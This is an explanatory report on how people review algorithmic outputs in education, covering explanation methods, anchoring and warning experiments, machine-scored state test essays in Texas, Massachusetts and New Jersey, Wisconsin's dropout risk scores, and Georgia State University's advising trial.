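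The researchers suspect that educators chose the chart that matched what they already believed. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the factors educators had named beforehand agreed with their chosen chart only about a quarter of the time. The charts also showed averages for a whole course, and a teacher might be better at judging an explanation about a student she knows. Still, 86% of the educators drew ideas for improving the course from explanations of this kind, so being able to act on an explanation evidently doesn't show that it is correct.

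Newer work suggests that disagreement between explanation methods depends on the model and on how one measures it. *Explainable AI and Machine Learning for Exam-based Student Evaluation* (2025) predicted university students' grades with ridge regression, essentially a weighted sum, and such a simple model leaves the methods less room to differ. The paper reported that SHAP, LIME and an overall ranking largely identified the same factors.

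The problem persists with more complex models, at least in lending, where much of the recent research is. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors in predicting credit risk but put them in quite different orders. LIME's top factor came eleventh under SHAP. The order matters when a screen has room for only three reasons. Averaging the two rankings doesn't help, because it produces a third order that neither method supports. *XALIGN* (2026), also tested on credit data, instead shows the user where the methods agree and treats the rest as uncertain. A teacher with 30 flags to check may not have time to work through that.

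The method used to explain a risk score can change what a reviewer decides. Suppose an adviser knows that Maria was absent because she was in hospital. Two methods could explain the same risk score with different lists of reasons. If absences come first, the adviser will probably clear the flag. If quiz results come first, the adviser may never think of the hospital stay and may leave the flag in place.

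### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A school can also change when the reviewer sees the AI's output. A reviewer who sees it before forming their own judgement may stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that attributed poor decisions to anchoring in a task where people predicted students' performance. Asking reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the output should prevent this.

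In their own experiment, each of the 59 trainee teachers made 25 predictions from eight facts about a student, including earlier grades, absences and parents' education. Half saw the AI's prediction at the start, and half made their own first. The order made no significant difference to accuracy, but those who judged first were less sure of their final answers, especially when they disagreed with the AI. In those cases they rated their confidence at 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.9 for those who saw the AI's prediction first.

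Wang and colleagues treat this as a drawback. They argue that when people often disagree with the AI, judging first undermines their confidence, then their trust in the AI, and finally their accuracy. The simple averages don't support this. When their answers differed from the AI's, trainees who had judged first were off by an average of 0.82 grade points, compared with 0.99 for those who had seen the AI's answer first. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the researchers argue. In their own model, greater confidence was directly associated with larger errors, so a little less confidence may not be bad for a reviewer.

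With only 59 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even if judging first doesn't improve accuracy, it gives the school a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the school can later check how often the AI changed a right judgement into a wrong one. But the reviewer has to do the whole task every time, and schools often buy the software to save that work.

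### Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are the easiest of these measures to introduce. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments on an invented medical task. Participants decided whether a patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all of the same kind. Participants then continued without the AI.

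In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. On the pictures where the AI was wrong, these groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The researchers conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy rate, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group told nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted phase.

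A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes gave mixed results. In the second experiment, with 198 people, it cut errors on the misleading pictures from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with 243 people, it hardly helped while the AI was on:

| Group in the third experiment | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
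| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The figures are for the kind of picture on which the AI was wrong. People who never had the AI found these pictures easy, so its advice caused most of the errors among both warned and unwarned participants. After the AI was removed, unwarned participants still made its mistake significantly more often than people who had never used it. Warned participants did not differ significantly from either group.

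Many participants already knew that the AI was fallible. In the first experiment, the group that was told nothing estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed its bad advice more than any other group. They had no way of knowing which recommendations were wrong. A teacher who hears that one mark in five is wrong has the same problem, unless the school can also tell her where the errors tend to be, for instance in long answers or in work by pupils who write in a second language.

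A warning could also make people reject good advice. That didn't happen in the first experiment, where all three groups did about equally well on the other pictures. But the task was so easy that people could see for themselves when the AI was right. A warning might well lead to more wrong overrides in a harder task, such as judging tutors' praise, but Vicente and Matute didn't test that.

### A trial of reasons and context for teachers

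Goulas and colleagues, who also ran the Greek experiment, designed *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* to test explanations on schoolteachers marking students' work. They planned to recruit 1,500 teachers for a nine-minute online survey in which each would mark several short, realistic examples. Some would see no AI mark, some a suggested mark, and some the same mark with a one-sentence reason and a brief account of the task and the marking criteria.

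Unlike in the Greek experiment, the researchers would vary whether the AI's mark was right for some of the examples, so they could measure how often teachers both accept good marks and reject bad ones. They would also ask about workload and compare how much teachers' marks vary with and without the AI.

Data collection was due to end by January 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 1 October 2025, lists no results.

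The design adds the reason and the context together, so if teachers do better, the researchers won't know which one helped. The context also covers only the exercise and how to mark it, not the student's illness, family or lost lessons, which the Greek teachers said an AI would miss.

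## State test essays scored by machine

In the experiments so far, a person reviewed every AI suggestion. American states that score test essays by machine mostly skip that step, because they use machines to save money on human readers. Scoring every essay by hand would cost Texas another $15 million to $20 million a year, a state spokesperson told Menchaca for *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). A state therefore has to choose which essays people will read, either by picking some before it releases the scores or by waiting to see which scores somebody disputes.

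### Training and testing the engine

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the state's procedure. Students take STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, from third grade to high school. They first answer a new question in a field test. Educators pick answers that clearly illustrate each score, and human scorers use them as a guide when they score the rest. The state's contractor then trains the scoring engine on these human scores. The engine, which is not a chatbot, measures features of the writing, such as spelling, syntax and sentence variety, as well as its meaning, and estimates the score a person would give. The state told The Austin Chronicle that it trains its engines on 3,000 human-scored essays.

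The contractor, Cambium Assessment, holds back some of the human-scored answers to test the engine. Scorers rate each essay on its ideas (0 to 3) and its language conventions (0 to 2). Texas requires the engine to agree with people as often as people agree with one another, which is not a very high standard. Two human scorers gave the same rating only 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the grade and the trait, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the reading and writing tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

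A scoring engine works only for the questions it was trained on. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state went back to human scoring in 2024 because its engine wasn't ready for a batch of new prompts.

During the test period the Texas engine scores every essay, and three rules send some of them to people:

| Reason for sending an essay to a person | Share of essays, spring 2024 |
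|---|---|
| Random check | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer or unusual score | 3.7% |
| Low machine confidence | 16.5% |
| Total | 29.2% |

An answer counts as unusual if, for example, it uses many words that never appeared in the training essays. The confidence value comes from a separate statistical model, which uses the engine's output to predict whether its score will match a human one. Texas sends the least confident tenth to people, and these are often essays on the border between two scores. (The share in the table is higher because Cambium retrained the engine on that spring's essays, and both versions flagged some.)

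The human scorers don't see the engine's score, so they can't defer to it, as the Greek teachers may have deferred to an AI's mark. Their score replaces the engine's.

The engine's scores differed from human scores more often when its confidence was low. For ideas, which count for up to 6 points in the final score, the gap was two or more points on 17% of low-confidence essays, compared with 10% of essays chosen at random. But the engine had low confidence on far fewer essays than it scored confidently. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it would have been at least two points away from a human score on 7% or 8% of the essays it scored alone, or about 150,000 essays. The confidence rule caught about 90,000 such essays.

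### Essays that no person reads

About 70% of the Texas essays that spring had no human reader. Most of these were ordinary essays on which the engine was confident, but about one essay in ten received an automatic zero because it was blank, contained only a phrase like "I don't know", had fewer than nine words, was mostly in Spanish, repeated the same text, or largely copied the passage or question. In third grade, nearly 16% of essays received these zeros. The state's 2023 description suggests that essays coded this way go to people, but the technical report shows that these do not and that the random check also excludes them. Most of the zeros are probably right, but if the software wrongly treats an essay as blank, no scorer will see it.

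Massachusetts has a simpler rule for its own tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). In grades 3 to 8, people read 10% of essays as a check, plus any that the engine can't score, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Up to 90% of these essays therefore have no human reader. In grade 10, both the engine and a person score every essay.

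### The Massachusetts error

In mid-July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't match their essays, and told the principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two of the scores were off by a point or two. The third essay had a score of zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state told Boston.com that about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays had wrong scores (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The article reports one or two affected students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts averages nearly ten per district.

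The only cause the state gave was a temporary technical issue, so any account of why the routine checks missed it is partly guesswork. They probably missed it largely because it affected only 0.19% of essays. If those essays were spread evenly, the scorers doing the 10% check read about 140 of them, among some 75,000 others. Even if all 140 produced disagreements, the overall rate of agreement between people and the engine would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points. Human scorers often disagree with each other, so nobody watching the average would have noticed the drop.

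Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% of essays may not be enough. But a 20% check would have had the same problem, since the faulty essays would still have been about 0.19% of the sample. To find a rare fault, somebody has to follow up individual large gaps between the two scores, such as a zero from the engine and a six from a person. The state's description of its scoring doesn't include such a step.

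Massachusetts tested the engine carefully before the launch, but those tests couldn't have revealed the fault either. After a pilot found very high agreement between the engine and expert scorers, the state had the engine rescore close to 400,000 student answers from 2018, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019). These tests are good evidence of how the engine scores when it works properly.

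Routing essays by confidence might not have helped. As a hypothetical example, a glitch might have sent the engine an empty file instead of an essay. A blank answer is easy to score, so the engine would have given it a zero with high confidence, and under the Texas rules no person would have looked at it.

The teacher had the essays, the scores and presumably a year's experience of how these children wrote. That experience mainly helped in deciding which essays to check, because a zero is surprising for a child who writes decent paragraphs every week. It mattered less for scoring, since Crocker-Roberge could see from the essay alone that it deserved about a six, as any trained scorer could have.

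The teacher also had the chance to report the problem in time. Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report discrepancies. Families usually receive full reports later, in the fall. The state says it resolved the issue in early August. Still, the discovery was partly luck, since 145 districts had wrong scores and Boston.com mentions a report from only one of them.

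### Dallas's rescored tests

In 2024 the Dallas school district asked Texas to rescore 4,600 tests, and about 44% came back with higher scores after a person read them, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. (Menchaca gives the state's total for that spring as only 2,758 requests on reading exams. Dallas may have counted answers where the state counted tests.)

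Dallas chose which tests to send, and it had to pay $50 for each one that didn't improve. District officials said they limited the number for that reason, so they presumably sent the tests whose scores looked most clearly too low. The 44% figure therefore doesn't show that the engine gets 44% of all scores wrong.

Success rates elsewhere varied a great deal with what districts sent. The figures for 2025 below come from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), and those for 2026 from Menchaca:

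| Tests sent for rescoring | Number | Share raised |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade only, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small West Texas district, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| All Texas, 2025 (reviews still under way) | about 21,600 | 28% |
| All Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | about 21% |

The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that in Arlington, scores rose on 25% of the tests sent for rescoring in grades 3 to 8, but on only 16% of those for high school courses. Statewide, the success rate fell as the number of requests tripled, as would be expected if districts had begun to send less obvious cases.

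Disagreement between human scorers would raise many scores even if the engine were perfect. Two people give different ratings on a trait about a third of the time. If the second rating is as likely to be higher as lower, about a sixth of ratings go up on a second reading. With two traits per essay, roughly 17% to 25% of essays would gain points, depending on how strongly the two traits' ratings are correlated. As many would lose points, but Texas doesn't lower scores on review, so only the gains appear. Official scores add two scorers' ratings together, which makes small differences even more likely. Chance alone could therefore produce the statewide 21% in 2026.

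A Texas court made a similar point in July 2025 when it ruled against school districts that had challenged the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". In 2026, people had given the original score in 42% of the cases where rescoring raised it, so automated scoring can't explain all of the increases. People score only about a quarter of all answers, but their larger share of the raised scores doesn't make them worse than the engine, since Texas sends them the hardest answers.

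The third-grade results are harder to explain. In Dallas, scores rose on 85% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring, and nearly 40% of them gained four or more points out of ten. Chance differences between scorers are rarely that large. Scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests sent from across Texas, so the increases probably weren't just a result of Dallas being very good at picking badly scored tests. A state official attributed rescoring changes in general to variability in judging writing, which doesn't explain why one grade stood out.

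The random check is a better guide to the engine's overall accuracy because its essays were not chosen for looking wrong. The engine's score for ideas on these essays was within one point of the human score about 90% of the time. This figure only measures agreement with human scorers, whose own ratings vary.

### What a rescore request involves

A Texas parent who doubts a score has to ask the school district to request a rescore. The district's testing staff submit the request with a purchase order number, and the state charges the district $50 if the score doesn't improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. At that rate, the unsuccessful requests in 2026 would cost districts about $2.6 million.

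The time allowed can be short. For the June 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency gave districts from July 29 to August 4. Staff may also have little information. The state supplies images of the essays for its spring tests, but it provided no results for individual questions on the December 2025 tests. Without those results, a Texas teacher would have found it hard to make the comparison that exposed the fault in Lowell.

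A successful rescoring request can matter a lot to a student. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 rescored tests went up, and seven students who had believed for weeks that they had failed the English test learned they had passed. Some no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. The principal, Ben Jones, told The Dallas Morning News that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. The students' tests were rescored because the district took on that financial risk for them.

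When a state sends essays to human scorers before releasing results, the essay and luck determine whether a student gets a human reader. If the state waits for complaints instead, it depends on whether an adult notices a problem, knows the procedure and is willing to pay. Complaints also correct only scores that are too low, because hardly anyone disputes a score for being too high, and Texas wouldn't lower it anyway. A scorer who reads an essay before release can raise or lower its score. But complaints can expose faults that samples miss. The discrepancy period in Massachusetts has some of the advantages of both approaches, because schools can complain before families receive the full reports.

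A state can also review scores after release without waiting for complaints. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that Texas had raised the scores of about 27,200 students, or 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams in its annual review. The raised scores were for answers of a word or a short phrase, which the essay engine doesn't score. Experts might, for instance, give credit for "ferst" where the correct answer was "first". Every student whose answer qualified could benefit, even if their district hadn't asked for a review.

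### New Jersey's routing rule

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026, with Cambium as the contractor. Cambium's proposal assumed that human scorers would read 25% of written responses, and the state said these would include any that the system identified as "unusual" or "borderline". The plan called for more human reading than the year before, when an automated system alone had scored about 90% of essays, though news coverage focused on the use of AI. People would still read far fewer essays than around 2016. A former state testing director, quoted in the news agency story that Government Technology republished, said that a person and a machine then scored every piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely.

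Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wanted a different rule, under which a person would reassess the writing of any student who failed the machine-scored sections. This would send essays to human readers based on how seriously a mistake would affect the student, regardless of the engine's confidence level. A mistaken zero scored with high confidence, like the one in Lowell, would reach a human reader if it caused the student to fail. Beatty's rule wouldn't catch scores that were too high, and its cost would depend on how many students failed.

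The state released the high school results on August 17 and the others on September 18, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026). The tests and pass marks were also new, so comparing the results with the previous year's can't show whether the change in scoring made a difference. A better measure would be how often human scorers changed the engine's scores on flagged responses and on a random sample of the rest. In June, the department said in response to a public records request that it had not yet calculated reliability and score-accuracy data (*NJDOE OPRA Request W253184*, 2026).

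## Wisconsin's dropout risk scores

A dropout prediction has no effect until somebody acts on it, unlike a machine-scored essay, which counts unless somebody changes the score. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction gave schools such predictions through its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). By 2015 the system covered about 225,000 students in roughly 1,000 schools, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015). Its scores sorted students fairly accurately by their chances of graduating, but researchers could not tell whether the system had helped anyone graduate.

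### What staff saw

Twice a year, staff could log in to a state website and see a list of their students in grades 6 to 9. Next to each name was a score from 0 to 100, a margin of error and a colour: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high. The score estimated the student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score meant a high risk.

The state set the cut-off at 78.5. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student got a red label if the score plus the margin of error was below 78.5, green if the score minus the margin was above it, and yellow otherwise. The margin was about 3 points for almost everyone, so red meant a score below about 75.5. A blank meant the state had too little data from the previous year. The state told schools to investigate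 those students rather than assume they were safe.

The website also rated each student separately on attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. The first three ratings followed simple rules. For example, a student who missed more than 20 days in the previous year got a high-risk rating for attendance. The state hoped these ratings would suggest a response, such as an attendance programme for a student who was often absent, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems*.

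The score came from a combination of machine-learning models that used more than 40 facts about the student and the school. Each rating covered only one or two, so the ratings didn't explain the score, although they looked as if they did. In principle, a student could have four good ratings and a red label, and nothing on the screen would show why.

### What a score of 60 meant

The state told schools that a student with a score of 60 had data very similar to those of earlier students, 60% of whom had graduated on time. Even taken literally, this means most students with that score will graduate on time. Not all of the others will drop out, because a student who takes five years to graduate also counts as a failure.

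The 60% was also too low. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 students with whether they later graduated on time. About 80% of non-White students with scores near 60 did, as did about 80% of White students with scores near 35. The screen showed a margin of error of 3 points, but these scores were about 20 points too low for the non-White students and about 45 too low for the White students.

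The ranking was more reliable than the numbers. Students with higher scores did graduate more often, and if you took one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the scores would put them in the right order about 80% of the time. The three labels also separated students with quite different prospects:

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Share of all who did not (estimate) |
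|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 83% | nearly 97% | 37% |
| Yellow | 6% | 83% | 15% |
| Red | 11% | under 70% | 48% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. It suggests that a counsellor who looked only at names with a red label would have missed about half of the students who graduated late or not at all. More than a third of them had a green label.

### Race and family income

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, a leaflet for schools, compares a flag to a car's "check engine" light. It lists attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results as inputs. The state's web page adds the student's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes", which it says ensure that students are compared with those most similar to them.

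Neither document mentions race or family income, but the models used both, along with gender, disability, whether the student was still learning English, and the share of non-White students in the year group. The official guide to acting on the scores also left out race, gender and income, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*.

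A counsellor who didn't know that the models used family income could count a student's poverty twice, once in her own judgement and once through the student's red label.

### False alarms

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in 2023 that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues' figure for red labels is slightly lower, at just under 70%. The error rate for red and yellow labels together is about 74%, which may explain the difference. False alarms are common because most students graduate.

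The Markup also found that the predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. This seems to contradict Perdomo and colleagues, who found that non-White students graduated less often than White students with the same score. By their figures, a red label should have been wrong more often for White students.

Both findings can be true if they measure different things. A false alarm rate can be the share of red labels that turn out to be wrong, or the share of successful students who got a red label. A constructed example, with graduation rates close to Wisconsin's, shows how far apart these can be:

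| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Get a red label | 60 | 300 |
| Get a red label but graduate on time | 45 | 180 |
| Share of red labels that are wrong | 75% | 60% |
| Share of on-time graduates with a red label | 4.8% | 24% |

In this example, a red label is more likely to be right about a Black student than a White one, but a Black student who will graduate is five times as likely to get a red label as a White student who will graduate. The Markup's wording suggests that it measured how often red labels were wrong, but its finding is much easier to reconcile with the evaluation if it measured how often students who graduated had received red labels.

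Which measure matters more depends on what a label does. If it mainly makes teachers expect less of a student, it harms the many Black students who were labeled but would have graduated anyway. If it brings extra help, the ranking matters more, because a school that worked up from the lowest scores would have reached a White student before a non-White student with the same real chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues warn that DEWS may have disadvantaged non-White students in this way, though they could not tell whether it had widened the gap in graduation rates.

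### How schools used the lists

Schools didn't have to use DEWS. The Markup informally surveyed more than 400 districts, and 38% of the 80 that replied said they used it. Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple district, said of the state, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" In Racine, middle schools once used the scores, which predicted whether students would graduate, to pick students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

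Staff in the Cudahy district, near Milwaukee, first told The Markup that they hadn't known about the predictions but that counsellors were "excited about this resource". The superintendent changed her mind after reading the findings.

Two Cudahy students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, described their lives in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). Newton worked three jobs while attending high school and earning college credits. Townsend had changed schools several times, once because her parents took her out of a school that had failed to stop her being bullied. DEWS counted a recent change of school as a sign of risk but had no data on why she left that school.

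A counsellor could have known this, but that doesn't guarantee a better judgement. Townsend's counsellor wouldn't recommend her for advanced classes because her grades had slipped during a difficult year. Her parents and Newton encouraged her to apply anyway, and she wrote that she was enjoying the courses. The counsellor presumably made that mistake without DEWS, since the district said it didn't use the predictions.

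Staff who knew relevant facts about a student apparently had no way to record them in DEWS. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) proposed a new dashboard on which schools could add or remove names and record the help each student received. Knowles worked for the state and had helped to develop DEWS. Without these features, a counsellor who knew that a student had missed 25 days because of surgery could ignore the red label but not remove it.

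### The state's response

The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the analysis was racist and told The Markup, "It's math that reflects our systems." She also said the reporters fundamentally misunderstood how DEWS worked, but didn't say in what way. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the department said it used the past to predict the future so that schools could direct help to students and change the outcome.

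The state stopped providing the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs. The letter didn't mention race or false alarms. The department still says on its web page that the scores are unavailable and that it is evaluating the system's future. It advises schools to use their local data to decide which students need help.

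### Students on either side of the cut-off

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether DEWS had helped. This design compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Comparing all students with red labels to all students with green labels would have been misleading, because those with red labels were worse off to begin with. With a margin of error of 3, a student who scores 75.4 gets a red label and one who scores 75.6 gets a yellow label, although their records are almost equally worrying. If students just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the red label is probably the reason.

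The researchers looked at students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that logged in to the website at least once a year. They estimated that a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The uncertainty was large, and the estimate depended on how close to the cut-off the students had to be:

| Distance from cut-off | Students | Estimated effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
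|---|---|---|---|
| Within half a point | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Within one point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Within two points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

Perdomo and colleagues say that the choice of distance makes little difference to their conclusions, which is true of the main one, since all three intervals include zero. But the estimate falls by half when they include more students, so the 5-point figure they use in the rest of the paper isn't very reliable. The effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was smaller still, at 2.2 points, and also indistinguishable from zero.

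The study can't rule out that DEWS had an effect of 5 points on students with red labels. That would be a large effect, about the difference between a Wisconsin school with a slightly below-average graduation rate and one near the top. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had had no effect on these students, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

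The comparison also measures only the effect of a red label rather than a yellow one on students near the cut-off. If a counsellor ignored the colours and worked up from the lowest score, she would treat students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike. DEWS might then have helped students with scores of 30 without causing a jump in outcomes at the cut-off.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about the students and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other students. Among the 11% whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-and-district model.

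The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose that help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. Helping that many would produce about 360 more graduates whichever model chose them, because both groups have graduation rates low enough to rise by 5 points. A state can also rank schools without individual records and use the ranking to decide where to fund things that benefit a whole school, such as smaller classes.

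The argument assumes that help adds the same 5 points for everyone. If it instead led one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, individual scores would make a difference. The full model's group contains about 2,790 such students and the other group about 2,290, so the state would gain about 350 graduates with individual scores and 290 without them. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help could also have a larger effect on students chosen by school, who had better attendance and test scores and so may have been easier to help.

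Choosing by school works in Wisconsin because disadvantage is concentrated there. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. The researchers caution against applying the result to places such as New York City. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), a study of help for households, found that individual predictions did substantially better when the people in need were spread out, once it counted the cost of reaching them. Even in Wisconsin, choosing by school would miss struggling students in successful districts.

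Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, add that other researchers object to individual targeting on privacy grounds. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares better predictions with the capacity to screen more people, and finds that better predictions aren't always more important. A school could therefore choose to spend money on another counsellor instead of better software.

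The main lesson for someone reviewing individual flags is that a score may reflect the school more than the student. In the five high schools, about 70% of students graduate on time, roughly the same as among students with red labels statewide, so a counsellor there would probably get a long list of red names. Perdomo and colleagues found that within a school, the recorded facts about individual students were only weakly related to who graduated. The scores would therefore be a poor guide to whom to see first, and her own knowledge of the students would matter more. But sorting the list well wouldn't fix the shortage of staff or money that put so many names on it.

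### Why the labels may have had little effect

If the labels did have little effect, perhaps staff didn't look at them. According to log-in records, about two thirds of districts visited the website each year, and larger and poorer districts visited more often. But a district counted as visiting if one employee logged in once, and the records don't show whether the list ever reached a counsellor. The records also cover 2018 to 2021, while the students in the evaluation started high school between 2014 and 2017. The researchers could exclude districts that rarely logged in later, but they couldn't check who had looked at these students' scores at the time.

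Staff may also have looked at the scores but had no help to offer, which the history of DEWS makes plausible. The Markup reported that in 2011 the department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts, but the governor cut the money from the budget. The department began piloting DEWS the next year. Clune and Knowles cite an unpublished study of middle-school principals in which the link between scores and help was weaker than it could have been. They also point out that the state could offer data and training but couldn't make schools act, whereas Georgia State University had advisers who responded to alerts.

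The evaluation can't test this explanation because it measures the effect of a label, not of any particular help. A student with a red label might have received weekly tutoring, one conversation or nothing. Students who do get help may also not benefit from it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of universities' responses to such predictions, including automatic emails, extra coursework and meetings with advisers. None had consistently improved students' results.

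The remaining possibility is that staff learned nothing new from the scores. Teachers can already see when a student is failing and often absent. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that DEWS was less useful in small rural districts, where teachers know their students personally. But Clune and Knowles report that the state's lists and schools' own lists didn't always match, so DEWS flagged some students whom staff had not identified. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction encouraged schools to check for such mismatches by comparing flagged students with those already getting help.

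DEWS ranked students accurately, but staff might have ranked them just as well without it. The comparison at the cut-off deliberately uses students with nearly the same scores, so it tests whether the colour changed what happened to them. It can't show whether the scores gave staff new information. To find that out, a school would have to ask staff which students worried them before showing them the scores.

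Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that directly tested how risk scores affect judges' decisions. For 30 months from 2017, judges saw the scores of randomly selected defendants before deciding on bail. Seeing the scores made almost no difference to their decisions overall. The state could have tested DEWS similarly by withholding the scores from randomly selected schools and recording which students got help in each group.

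## Advisers' notes at Georgia State University

Advisers at Georgia State University in Atlanta logged their contacts with about 500 students during a randomised trial of intensive advising with automated alerts. Researchers in Wisconsin had no such record of what counsellors did with the state's dropout scores. The students who received intensive advising graduated at a higher rate than those who received ordinary advising. The advisers' comments show that they acted on facts missing from the students' records, such as a health condition or the lack of a permanent home. The researchers who analysed the log couldn't get the risk scores, so they couldn't tell how often these facts led advisers to disagree with an alert.

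### The trial

The trial, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), began in autumn 2016 at eleven large public universities in the United States. It covered more than 10,000 new students from low-income families or families without a university graduate. At Georgia State, a lottery gave 520 students specially trained advisers and left 517 with ordinary ones, according to *Discretion in the Loop* (Druchyna, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025).

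The trained advisers regularly reviewed each student's degree plan, watched for alerts and contacted students who seemed to be struggling. Each had about 150 students, half the usual number at Georgia State. Their software included a prediction of each student's academic risk, which students couldn't see.

Two evaluations, both titled *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, report the results after four years (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021) and six years (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023). Both exclude students who, for example, never enrolled or opted out, so their Georgia State figures cover 488 students with intensive advising and 476 without.

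| Georgia State students | Ordinary advising | Intensive advising | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade after four years (4.3 is the maximum) | 2.94 | 3.10 | 0.001 |
| Credits after four years | 85.5 | 91.1 | 0.029 |
| Graduated within four years | 29% | 33% | 0.134 |
| Graduated within six years | 61% | 68% | 0.018 |

The lottery makes it likely that the advising caused these gains, but it tested all parts of the advising together, so the gains could have come from the smaller caseloads, the degree plans, the alerts or the particular people Georgia State chose as advisers.

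### Why only Georgia State gained

Georgia State was the only one of the eleven universities with a significant gain. Across all eleven, 70% of each group graduated within six years. At the University of California, Riverside, 80% of students with intensive advising had graduated or were still enrolled, compared with 85% of the other group, but this difference is significant only at the evaluators' lenient threshold of 0.10.

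One of the eleven universities might do well by luck. If the advising had made no difference anywhere, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one of them would show a difference in graduation as clear as Georgia State's. For grades, the chance is about 1%, so the effect on grades is more secure. Georgia State also led the project and had years of practice with this kind of advising, so it was the most likely place for the programme to work.

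Rossman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The other ten universities stopped the advising after three years, while Georgia State continued. (The final report gives both 2020 and 2022 as the year Georgia State's advising ended.) The trial's advisers at Georgia State were their students' only advisers, but students at eight other universities also kept a departmental adviser. Some of those students were confused about what the second adviser was for, and some departmental advisers questioned the need for one.

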